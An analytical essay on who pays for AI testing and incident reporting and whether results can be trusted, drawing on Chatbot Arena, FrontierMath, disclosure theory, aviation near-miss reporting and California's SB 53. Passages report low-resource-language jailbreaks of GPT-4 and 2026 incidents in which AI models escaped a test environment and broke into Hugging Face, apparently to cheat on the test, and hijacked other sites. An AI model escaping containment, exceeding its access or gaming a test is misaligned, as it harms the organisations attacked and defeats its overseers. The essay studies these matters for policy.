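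A poor state loses more when it is kept out of AI tests, because tests cover only what somebody chose to check. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave harmful help with 79 per cent of the requests when the researchers tried several of these languages for each one. In English, the language in which most people had tested its safety training, the figure was less than 1 per cent.

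Today's models may well have closed that gap, but nobody can tell from tests in English. The Oxford and Carnegie researchers say that testing expertise sits in a few institutions and regions, while many countries mainly use AI built by companies elsewhere. A group funded by its members would sensibly begin with tests for their languages, laws and power grids. Opening the reports to everyone would let a country like Malawi read them, but it would not add a test in Chichewa.

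## Test results that serve the interests of those who produce or pay for them

A new test in Chichewa would do little for people in Malawi if they had no reason to believe the result. People seldom doubt weather records. An agency earns no more for measuring 12 millimetres of rain than 9, and a farmer with a gauge can check the figure.

Data are *neutral* if their producer gains nothing from one result over another and their users can check them. Rainfall readings usually meet both conditions. An AI developer's safety score fails the first, because sales and regulation can depend on it. Governments also have a stake when they want their own country's models to look the best in the world. Many scores fail the second condition too, because developers control who may test a model before its release.

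A producer with a stake in the results can still be accurate, and checking can make up for the stake. A grocer gains by overstating the weight of apples, but customers mostly trust the scales because they could weigh the apples again at home. Results are harder to trust when the producer has a stake in them and nobody else can check them.

### Publishing only some of the scores

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a formula much like the one used to rank chess players. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52 per cent.

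Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 unnamed models from Meta in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several scores is usually too high. To show this, Singh's team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If a developer entered 27 identical models, each with a margin of about 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too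 high.

The company, then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer who may keep the higher score still benefits from the chance difference. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected it to shrink towards zero as new votes came in. This is consistent with the 20 points above, because a margin of 20 points corresponds to only about a thousand votes. LMArena was therefore largely right that the harm from luck is small and temporary.

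LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, where eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so the critics also had a stake, which they disclosed. They began investigating because one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests.

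New votes do not correct for real differences between versions. LMArena sees it as a benefit that developers can use the site to find their best model, but the version that wins there is the one Arena's voters prefer. For example, Meta took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

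Meta denied training its models on test questions. But according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Private testing also gives developers data they can use for training, because each version on the site collects visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. A model they trained on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent of its contests on a related test, up from 23.5 per cent without the data. LMArena replied that the related test is a fixed set of 500 questions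 judged by an AI and cannot predict scores from human voters.

By April 2026 the company had changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results in private and withdraw a version at any time. Singh's team had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested limiting developers to three versions at once.

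Selective publication would do more damage to a safety test than to Arena, which mostly measures how much people like a model's answers. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a test passes 90 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A buyer who sees a pass from a single test can be 75 per cent sure that the model is safe. Now suppose the developer runs five such tests, each with independent errors, and publishes one pass if it gets any. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least once, but so will 83 per cent of unsafe ones. Although the developer has spent five times as much on testing, the buyer can now be only 55 per cent sure that the model is safe, compared with 50 per cent without any test.

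### Paying for the test

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems secret. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 per cent, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

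Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study problems that are also used to test its competitors' models.

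More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a complaint that most of them had expected only Epoch to use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that raised the complaint, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying that it needed permission to name OpenAI in public but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

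OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. Nobody has shown otherwise. The timing also supports OpenAI, which had the problems for at most a few months before it announced the score. But outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise that is hard to check, because the company with the record score also had the answers.

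The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI never received were supposed to settle such doubts, but Epoch was still finalising them when it published its explanation, after OpenAI had announced the score. Fifty problems is also a small sample. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems might easily score from 13 to 37 per cent on the set, so it could reveal wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

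Epoch ran a better check in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and the model scored about 10 per cent. The earlier score could still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But for about four months the public had only the higher score, which came from the company selling the model.

Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, but Epoch says that a benchmark on this scale needs substantial resources, which OpenAI was willing to provide. Mathematicians and OpenAI's competitors could also have used a hard, secret test, but the developer with a record score to announce paid for it. Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected something similar, because in their theory the party with the most to gain supplies the good. In the alliances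 they studied, though, the large ally's money bought the same protection for every member, while OpenAI's money also bought it an early look at the problems, which made the benchmark less useful to everyone else.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Testers sometimes have a good reason to keep results secret. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and several other organisations published the results of a test with 322 questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. Expert virologists with access to the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

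Both governments and terrorists would want to know these results. The researchers published the scores but not the full set of questions, which might have helped people misuse viruses and would have ended up in training data. As a result, few outsiders can judge whether the questions measure skills a terrorist would need, and much of the debate about the danger depends on that.

Security weaknesses raise the same problem. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published tests of five language models already on the market. All the models whose safeguards it tested were highly vulnerable to simple *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. But the institute replaced the models' names with colours, so a bank choosing between the five could not tell from the results which to avoid.

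Hiding the names may have protected the public from attackers, but it also spared the companies embarrassment, and the institute depended on their goodwill for early access to their models. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. This makes sensitive results harder to deal with than a hidden leaderboard score, because a developer that wants to withhold a bad result can often give a respectable reason.

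Test results can also be biased toward overstating danger. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, and some researchers dismissed this as publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful, so investors may see an alarming result as good news. Readers who know that a company has a stake in a result may therefore still not know whether it overstates or understates the danger.

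As a partial remedy, *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests keeping the questions secret but publishing who wrote them, who has seen them and how testers score the answers. This would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath, where the objections were about who owned the problems and who had access to them, and hardly anyone demanded to see the problems themselves. It would help less with the five coloured models, because buyers lacked the result itself.

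### Plenty of money, little of it independent

Arena sells companies detailed analyses of how their models perform. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's revenue reached a rate of $100 million a year in June 2026, eight months after it launched this service. At that rate, Arena takes in about as much every three weeks as GEO's Trust Fund received in 2024. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and Arena released an index meant to measure how AI departs from human values.

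Arena is better funded than one would expect from GEO's finances. Developers pay for its analyses because they help improve their products. The benefit goes privately to the developer that pays, so there is little free riding.

Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena therefore ranks the companies that pay it. It has some protection against favouring one of them, because the others would object, and it has published its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the calculations. But the large developers have a common interest in rules that suit them all, such as keeping the scores of unreleased versions private. Arena's income is also less secure than it looks. Its chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use, so they could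 stop as suddenly as the United States stopped paying GEO.

A formula in *The Benchmark Ceiling* shows why more money of this kind does not buy more trust:

score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Validity here measures how well the questions separate the best models from one another. Spending on better questions raises validity, so the noise matters less, but in this formula it does not change the bias. If a developer pays for more and harder questions and sees them all in advance, the score will be more precise but just as biased.

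The paper also proves that a private producer of benchmarks spends too little on validity if it captures only part of the value. In the example of the four states, the best amount to spend on the archive is 25, but a producer that captured half the value would spend only 6.25. The examples of Arena and OpenAI suggest that the share captured depends on what the test is for. A developer captures nearly all the value of learning about its own model, and pays for that readily. It captures much less of the value of giving outsiders convincing evidence, and if the model is unsafe, the value to the developer may be negative.

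AI testing therefore mainly lacks independent money, meaning money from payers who do not gain from one result over another. If the good to be funded is a result that outsiders can believe, it can be badly underfunded even in a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars. GEO's accounts can't show this kind of shortage, because a franc pays for the same clerk whether it comes from Washington or Pretoria, whereas the source of a test's funding affects whether outsiders can believe the result. Developers could make their money more independent by paying through a fund they don't control.

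### Interests in Earth data

Rainfall is an easy case. Other Earth data can be politically sensitive, or can earn money for the agencies that sell them. Since 1997, American law has stopped US companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers.

Those who produce data sometimes also have a stake in the results. In the 2000s the Chinese government judged cities partly by how many "blue-sky days" they reported, days when an air pollution index stayed at or below 100. Two economists, Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang, examined the figures for 2001 to 2010 and found that about half the cities had reported suspiciously few days just above the limit. Local officials were reporting on their own performance, much as an AI developer does when it tests its own model.

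Brazil's space agency had the opposite problem. Its data were sound, but the government disliked them. In June 2019 the agency's satellite alerts showed 88 per cent more clearing in the Amazon than a year earlier. President Jair Bolsonaro called the figures lies, and the agency's director lost his job in August. Removing him couldn't hide the clearing, because other people had satellite images of the same forest, many of them free. The agency's more careful annual survey later showed that clearing had risen by about a third.

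Donors have also tried to shape GEO itself. In spring 2025 the United States proposed changes to the plan for carrying out GEO's new strategy. According to GEO's *66th Executive Committee Meeting* (2025), US officials wanted the language to match national priorities. They said the changes concerned wording, not substance, and were meant to secure continued American participation. The European Commission replied that some were not broadly acceptable, and defended the plan's links to the UN's development goals, environmental treaties and equity.

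The co-chairs found a way to avoid a vote on the disputed wording. The committee agreed to propose that the Plenary receive the plan for information and leave it open to comment. The work programme, which lists GEO's projects, would still go to the Plenary for a decision. At the same meeting, the United States asked the committee to replace "transparency" with "timely reporting" because it thought the first term had negative connotations. The committee's recorded conclusions still use "transparency".

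It is hard to say how much of this influence came from money. GEO decides by consensus, so even a member that had never paid could have blocked the plan. But a threat to leave matters more when it comes from the largest contributor, whose funding for the year was still uncertain.

The edits changed GEO's statements about its aims but did not change any measurements. A donor with this influence could still do harm by steering GEO away from a subject, such as climate change, so that nobody links the relevant data. But the rainfall records would stay the same, and the agencies that own them do not answer to GEO. A developer that pays for a test may influence the questions, which version of the model is tested and whether the results are published.

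The difference between Earth data and AI tests is large, but it is one of degree, because both can affect their producers' interests. Outsiders can usually check Earth data because several countries have satellites and anyone can measure the weather. They can check a released AI model in much the same way, as Arena did with Llama 4 and Epoch with o3, and in both cases the score fell. Before release, when a bad result could still delay the launch, outsiders have to rely on the developer or on testers it has admitted. GEO is therefore a reasonable guide to tests of models that anyone can use, but a poor one to tests of models that only their developers have.

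## Incident data: why developers report or stay silent

Outsiders who can't test an unreleased model at least know that it exists, but they may not know about an accident inside a developer's offices. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and reads a customer's files before an engineer shuts it down. The engineer could describe the accident in an afternoon, and the description would help every other company that runs similar tests. But publishing it could drive away customers, give a lawyer evidence and show competitors how the company's systems work.

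GEO never has to ask its members for information that could hurt their reputations. A government that pays into the Trust Fund gives up some money. A weather agency that publishes its readings usually gives up very little, because rainfall records don't reflect badly on it. But an AI developer that reports an accident harms its own reputation, so more money wouldn't supply the missing reports. If a donor doubled the budget of a database of AI accidents, the database could hire more editors, but they still couldn't describe events that only the developer knows about.

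### Where the existing records come from

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it with grants, sponsorship and volunteers. Anyone can read it or submit a report, and a public leaderboard ranks the people who submit the most. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the database accepts alleged harms and near-harms, so an entry does not prove that an AI system was at fault. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database.

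The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is free to read. By the same count, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident. It is larger mainly because a news service supplies it with articles already grouped by event, while editors at the AI Incident Database work through reports one at a time. Compulsory contributions from member states cover the OECD's core budget, so it is less vulnerable than GEO to losing a donor, although donations pay for many of its projects.

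Both collections depend on journalists. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that outsiders can't analyse the incident records that developers keep private. Near misses rarely make the news, and Sidhu's team found no widely used system for collecting them in AI, although such systems are normal in older high-risk industries.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, share information through a private channel. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement between its six members covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models (such as a new jailbreak), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example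 to design a test or repair a safeguard. None of these categories covers accidents as such, though a report of a weakness may well begin with one.

The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks among the things members have shared. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or two of them supply most of the material. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies next, but the public has no access to the exchange.

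### How often companies report what the press already knows

Nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two independent catches, but that method fails here because the big public databases aren't independent: they draw on the same newspapers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often companies tell their investors about incidents that are already public, which is easier to measure.

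The researchers started with 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016 in three public databases and collected 18,229 filings that 328 of the companies involved had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. An AI model sorted these incidents, and every passage about AI risk in the filings, into 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples of its work. The researchers could then see whether a company had warned investors about the kind of risk an incident involved, and whether it had reported the incident itself.

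Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. For half of the incidents, they never mentioned the kind of risk involved, before or after. They had named the kind of risk for 67 per cent of technical failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for it, and it is hard to sue over a harm to society such as a loss of press freedom.

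General warnings do a company little harm. In 845 cases the company had named the kind of risk both before and after the incident, but in 746 of these it left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk. A reader of the filings would learn that such accidents were possible but would almost never learn that one had happened.

The 1.7 per cent covers only disclosures in securities filings, so it does not estimate how many accidents developers admit to. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to an investor, and a company as large as Alphabet could honestly decide that one bad answer from a chatbot would not. Some companies may have described an incident on their own websites but left it out of their filings. The study also excludes companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents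 than any company in the study except Alphabet. Every incident in the study was already public, so these companies had less to gain from silence than a company whose accident nobody has noticed.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in theoretical models that companies may disclose even very bad news without being legally required to, as long as everybody knows they have it.

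Suppose ten developers each had a different number of serious incidents last year, from one to ten. Customers know this, but not which developer had which number. Each developer can publish its number or say nothing, but can't lie, because a false figure would be easy to expose. If all ten say nothing, customers assume the average, 5.5, for each of them. The developers with five or fewer therefore gain by publishing.

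Customers now know that the silent developers had between six and ten incidents, an average of eight, so the developers with six and seven publish too. The remaining three average nine, so the developer with eight publishes. The developer with nine then publishes as well, because customers would otherwise estimate its count at 9.5, the average of the last two. Customers can then infer that the last developer had ten, even if it stays silent.

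Buyers assume that a developer has run the popular benchmarks on its new model, so when a score is missing, they are likely to suspect that the model did badly.

### When silence is safe

The argument fails if a silent company may have nothing to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A developer that has had no accidents can't easily prove it.

Suppose there are 100 developers. Last year, sixty had no incident, twenty had a minor one, and twenty had a major one. Customers who knew a developer's record would value its product at 100 if it had no incident, 90 if it had a minor one, and 40 if it had a major one. Customers know these numbers but not which record each developer has.

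| What happened | Developers | Value if customers know | Value if the developer is silent | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 60 | 100 | 85 | Stays silent, because it has no proof |
| Minor incident | 20 | 90 | 85 | Reports |
| Major incident | 20 | 40 | 85 | Stays silent |

The 85 is the average value of the 80 silent developers, 60 of them worth 100 and 20 worth 40. A developer with a major incident would lose 45 by reporting it, so it stays silent, as do those that had no incident. The public record then contains 20 minor incidents and no major ones, and a reader could easily conclude that AI was safer than it is. If a minor incident lowered a developer's value to 80, nobody would report anything, because silence would be worth 84.

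The sixty developers without an incident also lose, because customers pay 85 for a product worth 100. They would welcome a law that made everyone report. Such a law would move some value from developers with major incidents to those with none, but leave the developers' combined value at 8,600. The net gain would go to other people, such as customers who could choose better and engineers who could avoid repeating someone else's accident.

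A developer reports a major incident voluntarily only if it expects people to find out anyway. Suppose a developer that reports an incident is worth 40, and one caught hiding an incident is worth zero. If all the other developers report theirs, one that hides an incident successfully is worth 100, because outsiders assume it had none. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 60 per cent.

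The model also gives companies a reason not to look too hard for accidents, because a company that has not detected one can truthfully say it knows of none. Monitoring also costs money, even for a company that wants to find accidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

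In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account, according to another Fortune article that month.

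Here the chance of discovery was high, because the victim had the evidence and had already gone public. Another incident came out more slowly. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed attack in May, in which its agents had hijacked a German website. CBS News reports further disclosures by the company in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The theory predicts roughly this once everyone believes that a company has something to report, because staying silent is then no longer safe. But OpenAI was also under investigation, and may have preferred to publish before the authorities did.

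The legal consequences may discourage other developers from being open about incidents. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state may be right on both points, but a lawyer at another company could still conclude that publishing a detailed account of an accident would help the other side in a lawsuit.

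### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an unclear instruction and nearly flew into a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew who had not heard the warning made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting near misses. Few pilots wanted to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

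A pilot sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then remove identifying details before adding the report to a searchable public database. They send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

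That waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Filing a report takes little effort and only those who file are protected, so the scheme doesn't have to rely on pilots' concern for strangers. The FAA pays for the system from public funds, so its income doesn't depend on whether airlines like what it publishes. The running costs are small compared with those of regulating aviation, and a donor could probably have covered them, but money alone would not have persuaded pilots to trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes.

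Pilots choose which incidents to report, so NASA warns against using the database to estimate how often a hazard occurs. A separate government board investigates serious accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information, and airliner crashes are hard to hide. The voluntary scheme therefore adds near misses to a nearly complete record of accidents, and AI has no comparable record.

The scheme would also be hard to copy for AI, because reports would be harder to anonymize. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the reporter's anonymity as one of seven basic design choices. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, so removing a name usually hides the person. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a description of how a model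 escaped from its test environment might be enough to identify the company.

Another difference is that pilots report their own mistakes, while an AI engineer would usually be exposing an employer. California's AI law protects some employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies face a penalty of only $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections. No single agency could offer a developer what the FAA offers a pilot, because state prosecutors, foreign regulators and injured customers could all still sue.

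### What developers must report by law

A law can stop developers from staying silent by requiring them to report incidents, provided it covers the right events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

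State officials told Mission Local that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet this threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). According to the article, the law also did not cover the incident involving the German website, or those in which models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The law was written partly to collect evidence about AI accidents, but it did not cover the best-known ones of the year. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

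OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would stop developers from avoiding bad news by not looking for incidents. One executive told Fortune that smaller competitors might struggle to afford the safeguards. OpenAI could also gain if the rule exposed other companies' accidents, and it has little to lose because its own are already public.

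New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027, so developers will report the same rare events sooner. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days, and any other serious incident within 15 days. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Like California's law, it mostly leaves out near misses.

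The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be kept out of compulsory reporting schemes. It says broad duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and companies would tell one another less if sharing a problem with the Forum also obliged them to tell the authorities. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to do the reporting, but NASA's experience suggests they are right that fear of punishment discourages it. Unlike the Forum, NASA publishes what it learns.

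Very little of what developers tell California will reach anyone else. The Office of Emergency Services accepts confidential reports from developers and from members of the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the state may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. The public will get an annual summary without company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027 and may be short, because the year's most famous incidents did not qualify for reporting.

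Keeping incident reports confidential makes SB 53 easier to obey. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a company with $500 million in revenue would lose $5 million a year if bad publicity cut its sales by one per cent. Such a company might well pay the fine to avoid publishing an accident, but it has much less reason to hide one from an office that won't tell its customers. California therefore gets more honest reports, but engineers at other companies learn almost nothing from them.

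The EU shares reports somewhat more widely, because national authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents. But Allmendinger and colleagues note that the Act does not require providers to tell the public. They think public disclosure would do more to change behaviour, and cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

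Even if all these governments pooled their reports, they would have trouble combining them. Sidhu and colleagues found that official and proposed reporting forms ask for different details about the system, the cause and the people harmed, and that it is often unclear whether a fault that recurs in many places counts as one incident or many. Somebody would have to agree on a common form and match the records. GEO's secretariat does this kind of work for Earth data, but a government that has already read its own developers' reports would have little reason to pay for the same work on AI incidents.

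## Who pays for shared AI testing now

A government will often pay to test AI for its own purposes even if it has little interest in sharing what it learns. Most public money for AI testing therefore goes to national institutes, and only a small part to funds with several contributors.

| Payer | Latest figure | What the money buys | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests of models, research, testing software | Home government; software and some findings free to all |
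| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026; request of $28 million for 2027 | Tests of American and Chinese models, guidelines | Home government; guidelines and some findings free to all |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million in contracts (2025 tender) | Outside help with testing under the AI Act | Home regulator |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Research and testing | Mostly home; some money pooled |
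| Singapore's institute | S$50 million to found its parent centre (2022) | Research and testing methods | Home government; some methods free to all |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million (2025) | Setting up the institute | Home government |
| India's AI programme | About 205 million rupees, or $2.3 million, over five years (2024) | Projects on safe and trusted AI | Mostly home |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million by February 2026 | Research grants | Pooled |
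| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million (2023) | Grants to independent researchers | Pooled |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | About $25 million for one programme begun in 2023 | Benchmarks for AI agents | Mostly free to all |
| Donors to METR through the Audacious Project | $17 million (2024) | Independent evaluations | Published reports free to all |

These sums cover different periods, and some pay for research as well as testing, so a total would be meaningless. The British institute describes the £66 million as its yearly funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. British spending plans usually cover several years, so the extra money is probably not a yearly sum.

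Budget figures for the American centre, CAISI, differ. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, starts from $11.0 million. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. The sources may be counting different parts of NIST's spending, but all three figures are much smaller than the British one.

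A full total would also include Japan, South Korea, France and Kenya. Japan's institute is part of a government technology agency and South Korea's is part of a public research laboratory, so a fair comparison would have to separate each institute's costs from its host's.

### Britain pays the most

Britain's £66 million (about $89 million) is six to nine times what the United States spends on CAISI, although the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. Olson and Zeckhauser found the reverse in NATO, where the biggest economy bore the heaviest burden.

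The theory can still explain this, because it measures a country's size by how much the country values the good, and Britain has its own reasons to value AI testing. The Treasury justified the new money by the need to protect the country from cyberattacks and biological threats. The money came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during tests. Ministers also want Britain to lead the world in AI safety. A country with few leading AI developers gains influence by having testers whom American companies want to work with. Britain gets these benefits whether or not anyone else uses the institute's work.

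The United States has less need for a large institute to get information. Most of the leading developers are American, and the government can press them for access, as it did in June 2026. Its intelligence agencies and national laboratories can also test models, and CAISI's budget doesn't cover their work, so the gap between British and American spending is probably smaller than the gap between the two institutes' budgets.

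Even so, Britain's share is large. If the EU and Australia spent their whole sums in a single year, Singapore's grant lasted five years, and CAISI had the full $15 million, Britain would still supply about 60 per cent of the yearly public money in the table. That is a larger share than the 41 per cent of GEO's Trust Fund that came from the United States. The countries missing from the table would have to spend nearly $30 million a year between them to bring Britain's share below half.

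### Why the United States wants to pay more

The American government cut its payments to GEO by 86 per cent in 2025, but it has asked for two and a half times as much money for its own AI testers. According to Gates and Szakal, the fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while funding for the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, would fall as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

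The reason given in the budget request is that CAISI is meant to speed up AI innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad, and American dominance over foreign competitors. CAISI is also meant to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and look for weaknesses in the most advanced Chinese models. NIST (2026) lists similar aims, including tracking the competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Few of these aims depend on what other countries contribute. For example, if Japan doubled its spending on AI tests, the United States would still want its own analysis of Chinese models.

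This makes American spending much less open to free riding than a donation to GEO. Canada can use an American guideline on how to run a benchmark, but it may get nothing from a classified assessment of a Chinese model. If the assessment were published, Canada might reasonably want a second opinion.

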